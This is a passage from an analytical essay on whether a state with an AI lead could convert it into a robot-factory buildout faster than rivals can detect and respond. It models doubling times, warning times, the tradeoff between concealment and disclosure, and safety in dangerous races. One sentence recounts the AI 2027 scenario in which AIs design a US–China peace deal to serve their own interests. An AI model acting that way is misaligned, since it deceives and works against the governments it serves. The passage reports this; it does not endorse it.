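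Leaders can also decide quickly without AI when they have forces ready and a clear deadline. On October 14, 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later, announced a blockade on October 22 and had it in place by October 24. Recognizing the threat had taken longer. The first missiles had arrived in September, and an official estimate that month had judged such a deployment unlikely.

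Kennedy might not have wanted a faster process. On the first day, he and most of his advisers leaned toward an air strike, and they moved toward a blockade only after several days of argument. An adviser that produced a confident plan within an hour might have led them to attack. A rival with good AI could therefore spend some of the time it saves checking whether it has understood the leader correctly, particularly if its response would be hard to reverse.

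## Whether a forecast buildout would outrun rivals' reactions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long estimated how long a state would take to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses these estimates to decide how quickly its inspectors must detect a diversion, so they check most often on the material a state could use soonest. The agency assumes the worst case, in which the state already has the workshops, has practiced on substitute metals, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb.

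The agency's guidelines in 2005, which Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, examines, held that detection should take about as long as making the parts. The actual goals were looser in some cases:

| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
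| The same materials in pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Cochran thought 7 to 10 days was a realistic time for turning metal into bomb parts, since Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But if inspectors aim to detect the work within one month, a state could finish the parts about three weeks before anyone noticed. Even if inspectors met the stricter deadline, they could not write a report, take it to the agency's board and get it to the United Nations Security Council in time.

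If detecting a conversion takes as long as the conversion itself, rivals have no warning time. The prospect of exposure may still deter a state, but a rival that wants to stop a conversion has to notice it early enough to choose a response and carry it out. In the robot-factory case, those two steps take 12 months.

### Why faster growth shortens the warning

The rival in that case recognized the program in month 12, when the leader had completed one doubling and had two to go. At 12 months each, they gave the rival 24 months of warning. In general,

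*W* = *D* × log₂(*T* / *S*)

where *W* is the warning time, *D* is the doubling time, *S* is the leader's capacity when the rival detects the conversion and *T* is the capacity the leader wants. The logarithm counts the doublings between *S* and *T*.

Much of what rivals see is new output, such as construction and deliveries, and a faster program produces more of it at the same capacity. Under steady growth, the leader adds about 0.69 × *S* / *D* each year, where *S* is its current capacity and *D* is its doubling time in years. A rival that watches new output will therefore notice a fast program at a smaller capacity than a slow one. As a result, halving the doubling time shortens the warning by less than half, whereas it would halve the warning if rivals always noticed at the same capacity.

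Suppose the leader wants 128 million robots, and the rival recognizes the conversion when the leader is adding about 700,000 a year.

| Doubling time | Robots at detection | Doublings left | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 million | 7 | 7 years |
| 3 months | 250,000 | 9 | 27 months |
| 1 month | 83,000 | About 10.6 | Under 11 months |

The rival detects the fastest program at a twelfth of the size at which it detects the slowest, but gets only about an eighth as much warning. Growing 12 times as fast leaves 3.6 more doublings after detection, but each doubling takes a twelfth as long. A small increase in speed lengthens the warning only if the rival would otherwise have detected the program with less than about 1.4 doublings left.

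A faster conversion can therefore leave a larger footprint, consistent with the first premise, and still give rivals less time to respond. A seven-year buildout would leave time even for imitation, which took about four years in the historical cases. A 27-month buildout would be too short for imitation but would leave time for the 12-month response in the robot-factory case. With one-month doublings, the 12-month response would come too late, though a rival could still bomb the factories if it decided to as quickly as Israel decided to bomb Syria's reactor.

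Delays in the data matter more when growth is fast. A three-month delay in trade figures spans a quarter of a doubling at the slowest pace in the table and three doublings at the fastest, where it cuts the rival's warning from 10.6 months to 7.6. But a signal that doubles every month should take fewer readings to recognize.

One-month doublings also require factories that go up in weeks. Suppose a leader's factories are productive enough to double every month if new ones could open immediately, but each takes a year to build. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

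*g* = *p* × e^(−*gτ*)

where *p* is the growth rate without delays, in this case about 8.3 a year, and *τ* is the construction time in years. The solution is a growth rate of about 1.6 a year, which means that capacity doubles every five months rather than every month. In the example of the 128 million robots, the warning time rises from under 11 months to about three and a half years. To get very short doubling times, a leader therefore needs to build factories much faster as well as run them much better.

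### How fast robots could multiply

*The industrial explosion*, which the research group Forethought published in May 2025 as a rough research note, divides a buildout into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. If ordinary manual workers performed as well as the best ones, their output might double, and if AI also ran every firm as well as the best firms are run, output might then triple. With more people moving into manual work, the note estimates that physical output could reach about ten times today's level within a few years.

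A tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings and would need less new construction than robots would. A rival that relied on satellite images of building sites might miss much of the gain, although ten times the output would still use far more steel, power and freight. But the tenfold figure is less certain than the robot estimates. One reader objected that most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so the manual workforce could not double quickly. Another thought the estimate could be far too low because it assumes that workers' productivity follows a bell curve, while the best workers may be many times more productive than average.

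In the second stage, robots build more robots without human labor. One of Forethought's two methods for estimating the first doubling times compares what factories produce with what they cost. Each dollar of physical capital in American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value in 2022, so capital could reproduce itself in about two years. AI managers might make that capital two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

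The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A simple calculation gives about five months. Forethought considers this too optimistic and raises it to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one year because cheap AI would replace some of the human labor in making robots. In the essay's appendix, Forethought concludes more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take a few years, rather than months or decades. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years.

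Binder gets about the same answer from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates how fast the whole economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested its output. He finds that it would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. (In the equation above, a one-year construction time would stretch a one-year doubling time to about 19 months.) Robots and computer chips make up so little of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the doubling time. People might want to consume some of the output, however, and an economy that reinvested only half would double every 20 months.

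Binder expects a slow start, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. This slow start would give a rival more time to recognize the conversion than a constant one-year doubling time would.

A leader could begin faster by converting existing factories. Todd (2025) estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that manufacturers could reach a billion humanoid robots a year within five years, largely by taking over capacity from the car industry. Todd puts current production at perhaps 10,000 a year, so this would take 16.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. That pace would not continue after the leader had converted the existing plants. Satellite images might show little new construction, but rivals would soon notice that the leader had stopped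 making most of its cars.

Epoch AI used factory construction times, component supply and the growth of comparable products to estimate how fast robot production could grow. For humanoid robots, production of 1.5 million to 3 million a year by 2030 seems plausible, with perhaps 10 million if everything goes right. Reaching 1.5 million to 3 million from Todd's figure of 10,000 a year in 2025 would mean doubling production every seven or eight months. Because production could grow this quickly from its small base without a secret program, a high growth rate alone would not reveal an early conversion.

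### When the doublings get shorter

As manufacturers gain experience, robots should become cheaper to make. If a robot takes half as many resources to build, the same factories can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Based on other industries, Forethought estimates that the resources needed per robot would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The figure for the economy as a whole is about three doublings.

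In the example with seven doublings, the first three would then take a year each, the next three six months each and the last one three months, for a total of 4.75 years instead of seven. The total would be about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and six years if it doubled after every five.

A rival that expected steady growth would underestimate how soon the leader would finish. Three years after detection, the leader would have 8 million robots, about 6% of its target. At one doubling a year it would need four more years to reach the target, but on the accelerating path it would need only 21 months. A rival that planned to copy the leader's factories over three years would realize too late that the leader would finish first.

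The rival could also detect the program after the leader had gained experience. If the leader had completed two of the three slow doublings by then, the remaining seven doublings would take only three and a quarter years. The rival needs to know how quickly the leader's costs are falling, which is probably harder to observe than the number of factories.

### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes how superhuman AI might arrive and what would follow. One of its two endings, in which the United States and China race, includes a buildout of robots. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. During 2028, both countries create special economic zones, where AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. Workers in augmented-reality glasses build factories by following the AI's detailed instructions, and most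 of the new capacity goes into building more. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. That rate equals 12 million a year, more than the optimistic figure of 10 million a year for 2030.

The scenario puts the doubling time at about a year if the zones were self-sufficient, and less because they can trade with the ordinary economy. A car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year, so a robot economy might do as well. The scenario also cites the Second World War, when governments converted car plants to make tanks and aircraft. In the scenario, growth accelerates by about one and a half orders of magnitude over a few years. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so it would then double every seven or eight months.

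*AI 2027*, Binder and Forethought all arrive at about a year, but their estimates are not independent. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting its comparison of factory output with capital, and *AI 2027* basically agrees with Forethought's treatment. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

Neither country in the scenario hides its zones, which attract trillions of dollars from investors and crowds of displaced workers. China's AI is two months behind in September 2027 and three months behind in November, and China builds its own zones at the same time. By 2029 both sides have enormous arsenals and negotiate a peace, although their AIs have designed the deal to serve the AIs' own interests. A short American lead does not bring industrial victory, because China does not need to detect the American buildout before starting its own.

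Forecasters have changed their minds about when such a race could start. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 had been the most likely year for AI as capable as people, but the median forecasts were somewhat later. The key milestone in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *AI 2027* has a similar milestone in March 2027.

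By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and it had again moved its forecasts slightly earlier. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the programming milestone would arrive in mid-2027. These revisions affect when a buildout might begin but give little reason to change its expected doubling time.

The August update also put the gap between American and Chinese AI at about seven months. This is close to the scenario's six-month gap in mid-2026, before China steals a model and narrows the gap. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together into one national effort, but this had not yet happened by August. If the gap stayed at seven months, the leader would have a longer head start than in the race ending, but its value would still depend on the doubling time.

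### What a lead is worth

If two countries have equal industries and grow equally fast, a leader that starts *L* months earlier stays ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

| AI lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.19 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 5 times | 128 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

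If the number of factories doubles every year, a three-month lead gives the leader 19% more factories than its rival. A rival that began with 20% more industry could offset this without catching up in AI. Even a two-year lead gives the leader only four times the production, as Binder points out, though that is already a very large advantage in a war of drones and shells. If the number of factories doubles every month, a three-month lead gives an eightfold advantage.

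These ratios assume that the rival follows the same path three, seven or 12 months later, and that neither side runs short of land or energy. They also assume that the leader starts converting its lead immediately. If its government took three months to decide how to use a three-month lead, it would start building at the same time as its rival.

As growth accelerates, a lead of the same length becomes more valuable. A leader that stays three months ahead has 1.19 times its rival's capacity while doublings take a year, about twice as much when they take three months, and eight times as much when they take one month. The leader gains little from being ahead in the slow early years, which are also when the rival has the most time to respond. By the time the lead is worth a great deal, the rival may have known about the factories for years. It could have used that time to build its own or to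 copy the improvements that make the leader's robots cheaper, which would reduce the lead.

A 19% industrial advantage is unlikely to be a decisive strategic advantage, but an AI lead can also matter in ways the industrial ratio doesn't measure. In *AI 2027*, officials worry that a six-month lead in hacking could leave an opponent blind and defenseless, which wouldn't require the leader to have more factories.

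### Critics who expect faster or slower growth

Some readers of Forethought's essay thought its estimates were much too slow. The essay treats animals as a guide to the fastest possible growth. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. One critic replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have found the fastest possible design, so a superintelligent AI could probably do better, just as engineers have built machines faster than a cheetah.

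Another forecaster expected factories to produce a billion humanoid robots a year about one year after superintelligence arrived. Starting from 10,000 a year, production would have to double about every three weeks. A leader growing that fast would reach its target within months of crossing the detection threshold, and few of the historical responses would be quick enough.

Engineers would first have to design such robots, test them and build the machines that make them. Forethought's animal comparisons show that matter can copy itself quickly, but not that AI could control the result. Forethought concedes that nobody knows how to give a fruit fly arbitrary instructions. It also expects robot technology to improve more slowly than AI software, since building and testing a machine takes longer than changing a program. Doublings within weeks therefore seem more likely late in a buildout than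 early, and the rival would probably have had some warning by then.

Other critics expected slower growth. A solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for the next one, which one reader argued takes about a year with current panels. Another replied that this is not a physical limit, since duckweed, a small floating plant, also runs on sunlight and can double within days. The first reader's objection is much stronger against a leader using today's technology than against one whose AI has invented better panels or practical fusion power.

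A rush to build robots would also raise the price of materials and energy. Binder thinks this would slow growth without preventing it, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that also gave up coal and gas would double closer to every two years. He makes a similar argument about tasks that people would still have to do. If people did one task in 20, the economy could grow about 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI might be able to do those tasks too.

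Economists have often predicted far smaller effects. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, and criticizes it for assuming that AI would hardly improve after 2023. He is right that such an estimate is a poor guide to an economy where AI can do all the work. But Binder's own figure assumes that machines can already replace workers throughout physical production, which robots in 2026 cannot do. Laws, local opposition or a preference for human workers could also slow the buildout, though a country that allowed robots would have a strong advantage over one that did not.

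The best guess from the evidence is that the early doublings of a fully automated economy would take one to two years each, with a slower period while the first factories open. At that pace, rivals that notice with several doublings left would have years to respond. Three-month doublings are plausible later if costs fall as they have in other industries. One-month doublings would require much faster construction and probably new kinds of machine.

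### Technologies that need no visible buildout

These warning times assume that the leader passes the detection threshold before it reaches its target. If a technology lets the leader reach its target with a footprint still below the threshold, the rival gets no warning, however slowly the leader works.

Forethought's third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Small things can usually copy themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them take in material faster. Some bacteria double within hours. One reader thought that a superintelligent AI might need only a single laboratory and a few days to start this process, in which case it could skip the robot factories.

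With a doubling time of one day, a rival that noticed when the leader was a thousandth of the way to its goal would have ten days left. That is slightly longer than Kennedy took to blockade Cuba after seeing photographs of the missile sites, but far too short for the rival to build anything comparable. A millionfold expansion would take 20 days. But nobody has made machines like these, and designing them might take many experiments that an AI could not speed up much. Forethought places nanotechnology last, after robots have transformed the economy, and if that order is right, rivals would see the robot factories first.

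New technology has made uranium enrichment harder to detect. Centrifuges need little space or power, unlike the electromagnetic plants that Iraq relied on. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year could fit into about 500 square meters and use less than 100 kilowatts. Heavy power use and giant buildings had become unreliable warning signs, so inspectors had to depend more on other evidence. Better robot designs could similarly make a rival's list of warning signs out of date, although factories that produce millions of robots would still need large amounts of metal and energy.

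A leader might also take over existing machines, as one critic suggested for the covert project in *AI 2040*. If AI with human-level skill appeared suddenly, new software could make cars and drones already in use more capable, without new factories. A simple extrapolation of production trends suggests the world could have about 300 million drones and 600 million wheeled robots by 2031. Most would belong to other people, and many would be too small or specialized for other work, but the later the AI arrives, the more machines there will be for it to run.

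## When revealing and racing beats concealing

The fourth premise is that an AI lead expires, so a leader that slows down to hide loses growth it can't get back. But a rival that hears nothing may start its own conversion later. A simple model can compare the lost growth with the benefit of delaying the rival. The model is only an illustration that uses invented numbers and leaves out attacks and politics.

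### A model of the timing

Suppose the leader and the rival begin with equal industries and grow equally fast once they start converting. The rival starts either when its reaction time *R* has passed since the leader became visible or when it reaches the same AI unprompted, at the end of its catch-up time *C*, whichever comes first. From then on, both industries double at the same pace, so the ratio between them stays what it was on the day the rival started.

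That ratio is 2^(*G*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time and *G* is the leader's growth so far, counted in months at full speed. For an open race,

*G* = the smaller of *R* and *C*

For a leader that hides for *h* months with a speed tax of *s* and then converts openly,

*G* = the smaller of (*h* + *R*) and *C*, minus *sh*

Suppose capacity doubles every 12 months, the catch-up time is 12 months, and the leader can hide for six months at half speed. If the rival's reaction time is six months, an open leader has grown 1.41-fold when the rival starts in month 6. A leader that hides delays the rival's start until month 12. By then the leader has grown 1.68-fold, because six months at half speed and six at full speed equal nine months at full speed.

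If the reaction time is 12 months, the rival starts in month 12 whatever the leader does. By then, the open leader's capacity has doubled, and the hidden leader's has again grown 1.68-fold.

| Leader's strategy | Rival reacts in 6 months | Rival reacts in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Open race | 1.41 | 2 |
| Hide for six months, and the secret holds | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Hide for six months, but the rival knows from the start | 1.19 | 1.68 |

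Concealment therefore helps only if news of the conversion would make the rival start sooner than it otherwise would. In the robot-factory case it would not, because the rival's response takes effect in month 24, just as its catch-up time ends. If the rival responds by building its own factories, it starts no earlier than it would have without the news, so hiding only slows the leader's growth.

The fourth premise is too weak, because a lead can expire and still be worth hiding. Suppose the rival would react within six months of learning about the lead, but would take 36 months to catch up without that news. The leader could hide for 30 months at half speed, then race openly for six, and be 3.4 times its original size when the rival started competing, compared with 1.41 times if it had raced openly from the start. The argument for an open race requires the lead to expire about as soon as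 the rival could react to news of it.

Hiding gains the leader three months of growth in the first column of the table and loses it three months in the second. A shorter doubling time makes those three months worth more capacity, but it does not change which strategy is better in either column.

### How much a heavier speed tax matters

When the rival would react in six months, a heavier speed tax shrinks the gain from hiding:

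| Speed tax | Leader's advantage after hiding for six months | Gain over an open race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 41% |
| 25% | 1.83 | 30% |
| 50% | 1.68 | 19% |
| 75% | 1.54 | 9% |
| 93% | 1.45 | 2% |

The last row uses the tax that the dates in *AI 2040* imply for a covert AI project under a treaty. Even at that rate, hiding is slightly better, because if the leader grows slowly in a month when the rival doesn't grow at all, the leader still gains.

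The leader loses by hiding when doing so doesn't delay the rival, which can happen if it hides for too long. In the same example, a leader that hid for all 12 months at half speed would have grown 1.41-fold, no more than in an open race. If hiding had slowed it any further, it would have grown less.

The leader can also make the mistake by misjudging how the rival would respond to news, which it rarely knows. For each month it hides, the leader is certain to lose *s* months of growth, but it delays the rival by a month only if news would have made the rival start sooner. A leader that wants the largest head start on average should therefore hide only if the probability that news would speed up the rival is higher than the speed tax. If the tax is 10%, a 20% chance is enough to justify hiding, but if it is 93%, the leader has to be almost certain that news would speed up the rival.

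Hiding a lead also helps only if the leader can keep it secret. Suppose there is an 80% chance that news of the lead would speed up the rival and a 60% chance that the leader can keep the secret. If these chances are independent and any leak comes at the start, hiding delays the rival 48% of the time. At a speed tax of one half, racing openly is then slightly better than hiding.

### Would news make the rival start sooner?

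The result depends most on the difference between *C* and *R*, which is also what the leader knows least about. This difference may be small for AI companies, because the strongest ones are already trying to build the best models they can. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 so soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that the announcement could not have prompted the work.

Governments have more room to speed up, as the Soviet Union did with its bomb project after Hiroshima. The United States had a satellite program before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, but President Eisenhower had chosen not to hurry it. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the launch surprised American policymakers and that Eisenhower gave the program new priority. An American satellite was in orbit within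 four months, although it helped a lot that the Army already had a suitable rocket. Proof that the United States was converting an AI lead might likewise persuade China to merge its AI companies into one national effort.

News can also help a rival by showing that a problem is solvable. In an economic model by Choi, two firms race through two stages of research without knowing how hard the first stage is. One firm's early success always helps the other by signaling that the stage is easier than it might have been. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) changes the model so that firms can keep their successes secret. A firm then helps its rival in this way only if one of them solves the first stage soon after the race begins. This suggests that an early announcement that robot factories can run themselves would be unusually valuable to rivals, since they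 might still be unsure whether to try.

The assumption of equal growth rates also matters, because it makes the leader's advantage permanent. If the rival had a better industrial base and doubled every nine months instead of every 12, it would erase a twofold advantage in three years and a 1.68-fold advantage in 27 months. Choosing the better strategy would then keep the leader in front for only nine more months.

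In the model, the rival can respond only by starting to build. This leaves out a preventive attack, which could set an open leader back by much more than a few months of growth. The model also assumes that the leader gains nothing from being seen, and the strategic literature has more to add on that point.

### What a state gains by showing a secret capability

Green and Long's 2020 article is about *clandestine capabilities*, military abilities that depend on secrecy to work. For example, a method of breaking into an enemy's computers may become useless once the enemy learns of it, because the enemy can repair the flaw it exploits, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has heard about it.

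Secrecy protects such a capability but prevents it from influencing anyone. Green and Long illustrate the problem in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), an earlier version of the argument, with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but it has not yet told anyone, so the machine can't deter an attack. If a state only claims to have a secret weapon, its rival may not believe the claim, and if the state proves it, the rival may learn what to fix.

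Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for example, favored saving them for the moment in a war when they would have the greatest effect. Green and Long argue that revealing them can be worthwhile in a long peacetime competition, depending on two conditions. A state loses less by revealing a capability if it has other ways to do the same job, and it loses its advantage more slowly if the rival would struggle to develop a countermeasure.

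| | Rival could counter it easily | Rival would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| State has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal |

Two examples from the 1980s fit opposite corners of the table. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a program called CANOPY WING for disrupting the Soviet military's command systems, possibly including those for nuclear weapons. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States kept the program secret. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that the Soviet government was lying about it. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

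### The evidence from submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Long described it in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast interview. In the 1960s the United States was very good at finding these submarines, whose movements could give early warning of a Soviet attack. It kept this capability very secret because it had few other sources of such warning and expected the Soviets to make the submarines harder to find if they learned how vulnerable the vessels were.

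But John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, and his spy ring revealed how well the United States could track Soviet submarines. The Soviets developed missiles with much longer ranges and began keeping the submarines close to home, where other forces could protect them. It took the United States years to regain some of its ability to find them.

By the 1980s, the United States was more confident that the Soviets would have trouble building quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about American tracking. Navy leaders began discussing the subject in public, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb.

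The case supports Green and Long's account of when states reveal, because the United States changed its policy as its view of Soviet abilities changed. It is weaker evidence that revealing worked. Long thinks revealing was fairly effective, but the Soviets had other reasons for some of their choices. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that the Soviets had long preferred a defensive navy and that longer-range missiles let them have one. They might have moved their submarines closer to home without Walker's information, though perhaps later.

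Long is more doubtful about revealing a capability in a crisis. The rival can back down, spend two years fixing the weakness and then raise the same dispute again, so the state has used up its secret to gain a short delay. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more optimistic. In their mathematical model of a crisis between two states, a state may reveal a new weapon in place of direct military pressure, to restrain a rival that is willing to risk war, or to make up for battlefield setbacks elsewhere. Both views are plausible, since a two-year delay may be worthwhile if the alternative is war. An AI leader with one-year doublings would expand fourfold in that time.

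### When the danger is copying

A rival can do more with what it learns than develop a countermeasure. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange about an earlier article, discusses the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from the state that has it to others.

Diffusion is a greater problem for an AI leader than for a navy that tracks submarines. A rival can do little to counter a robot factory, short of attacking it or cutting off its supplies, but it can build its own. Green and Long's second condition should therefore cover how quickly rivals could copy the capability as well as how quickly they could counter it.

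With that change, their theory implies different choices for different parts of an AI lead. The case for secrecy is clearest for an AI's ability to break into other countries' computers. Anthropic wanted people to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview could find, but a state that had hoped to exploit them would have lost much of its advantage. Revealing the AI model itself in detail is also a poor choice, since rivals can match a new model within months.

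Factories are better suited to disclosure. They keep working when people know about them, and a rival that wants to copy them has to find land, machines and power. A leader could therefore show its factories while keeping the design of its AI secret. Holmes suggests that a state can similarly show that its missiles can hit ships at a certain range without revealing their technical details. OpenAI did much the same with the mathematics papers written by its unreleased model.

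In the 1980s the United States partially disclosed its stealth technology. It let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft worked but, according to a former CIA official, also fed them misleading information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. This is consistent with the disclosure being safe, but the Soviets might have failed to build such a system anyway.

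The political benefits of openness could change the result of the timing model. When the rival would react in six months, hiding gives the leader 19% more capacity than an open race. If a visible lead attracted allies or investors who added 19% to the leader's factories, the two strategies would be equal. Holmes notes that countries tend to side with a likely winner, which suggests that a leader might attract this much help. But a visible lead could also frighten countries into siding with the rival.

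Revealing an AI lead may influence how the rival spends its money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing a weapon to provoke competitors into spending on defenses against something they only partly understand. This would help an AI leader if the rival bought air defenses instead of robots, but it would backfire if the rival put the money into its own AI, which seems the more natural reaction to news of an AI lead.

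Secrecy can also make weapons less effective. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practice with it in realistic conditions. A hidden fleet of drones could have this problem even if the factories that made it worked perfectly.

### Racing with a technology that could cause a disaster

So far, the leader has cared only about getting ahead. If rushing also makes a disaster more likely, it matters how rivals behave when they learn their positions in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states competing to build a powerful but dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or an advanced AI system.

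Chance gives each state a research capability, which is a number between zero and some maximum. Each state then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows research, so a state's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The better performer is more likely to win, but luck can also play a part. If state 1 has performance *k*₁ and state 2 has *k*₂, state 1 wins with probability

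1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of winning. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20.

The winner uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster occurs. A disaster is worth 0 to both states. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *η* to the loser, where *η* measures enmity. When *η* is close to 1, a state dislikes its rival's safe victory almost as much as a disaster.

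Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know neither their own capability nor their rival's, only their own (private knowledge), or both (public knowledge). The effect of moving from private to public knowledge is easiest to see in an extremely decisive race, where the better performer always wins. If enmity is 0.9 in such a race, a state with private knowledge chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1.9. With public knowledge, the leader chooses a level equal to its capability advantage divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1.

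| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster, private knowledge | Risk of disaster, public knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 50% | 0% |

If the states learn that they are equally strong, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they both keep reducing safety until none is left. If they learn that one is far ahead, the leader can be careful without much risk of losing, and the laggard has little hope of catching up by being less careful. If they don't know how far apart they are, the stronger state chooses the same moderate level of safety in both cases.

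Averaged over all possible capabilities, public knowledge can therefore be more or less dangerous than private knowledge. In the paper's main simulation, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners adds less to the chance of winning, and states that know they are close become careful again. States that know nobody's capability, not even their own, are always at least as safe as states with private knowledge, because they can't tell whether taking a risk would help them.

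Greater enmity makes states less careful in all three situations. Letting the loser also run dangerous tests has the same effect, since each state then benefits less from its own caution.

### How well the model fits real races

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example for each combination of knowledge and distance. The Space Race is their example of close rivals who know they are close, and most countries' decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is their example of distant rivals who know they are behind. Their examples of private knowledge are South Africa's hidden bomb program, where no race followed, and the American missile buildup of the late 1950s.

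The missile case shows how secrecy can make a race worse. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States hurried to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. But Khrushchev was bluffing as well as keeping secrets, which suggests that announcements by the leader in a race may do harm if rivals can't check them.

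The South African example is less convincing. The model is about close competitors, whereas South Africa was far behind the two superpowers and had no obvious rival in a race to the bomb. Its secrecy may have prevented a stronger international reaction, but that is a different effect from the one in the model.

The model also fixes what the states know instead of letting them decide what to disclose, so it can't directly show what a leader would choose. Capabilities are fixed, neither state can drop out, and each state makes a single choice about safety. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) relaxes the single-choice assumption by modeling two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. Each would prefer to slow down if the other did too. Competition pushes the technology to a risky level even when the firms observe each other perfectly, and pushes it further when their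 information is out of date. Prompt disclosure therefore seems more valuable in a race where both sides can still stop than Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest.

A rival that is behind may also be able to wait. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If an AI rival behaved the same way, showing it a large lead would make it more cautious. A very hostile rival might not respond this way.

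### Close rivals and distant ones

For an AI lead, the timing and safety arguments about disclosure tend to conflict. In the timing model, racing openly is better when the rival would soon catch up anyway, which usually means it is close behind. But in a decisive race, telling close rivals that they are close gives both sides the strongest reason to neglect safety. When the rival is far behind, the leader can grow more by hiding its lead, but revealing it would do more to discourage a dangerous race.

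This conflict is more serious when the race is more decisive. If factories double once a year, a leader that cuts corners to gain three months takes a large risk for a small advantage. Openness could then be both the faster strategy against a close rival and the safer one. If factories doubled every month, the same three months would be worth far more, and two states that knew they were nearly level would each have a strong reason to skip tests that might reveal a dangerous fault in their AI.

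## Whether an open race provokes attack

A rival that learns of the leader's advantage could attack instead of racing. The fifth premise of the argument for an open race is that the rival won't attack, or at least that an attack is unlikely enough to risk.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that because war destroys things both sides want, under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. For example, if they divided the prize in proportion to their chances of winning it, each would get more than it could expect from a war that damaged the prize. They might still fail to agree because each has secrets about its strength and a motive to bluff, or because of a *commitment problem*, where they can't trust each other to keep the bargain. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but nothing forces it to honor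 them later, so its rival may attack while the rival still has a good chance of winning.

### How fast a shift in power has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when such a shift leads to war. In his model, a rising state (1) and a declining state (2) divide a stream of benefits. Either can fight for the whole stream, but fighting destroys part of it. War breaks out if

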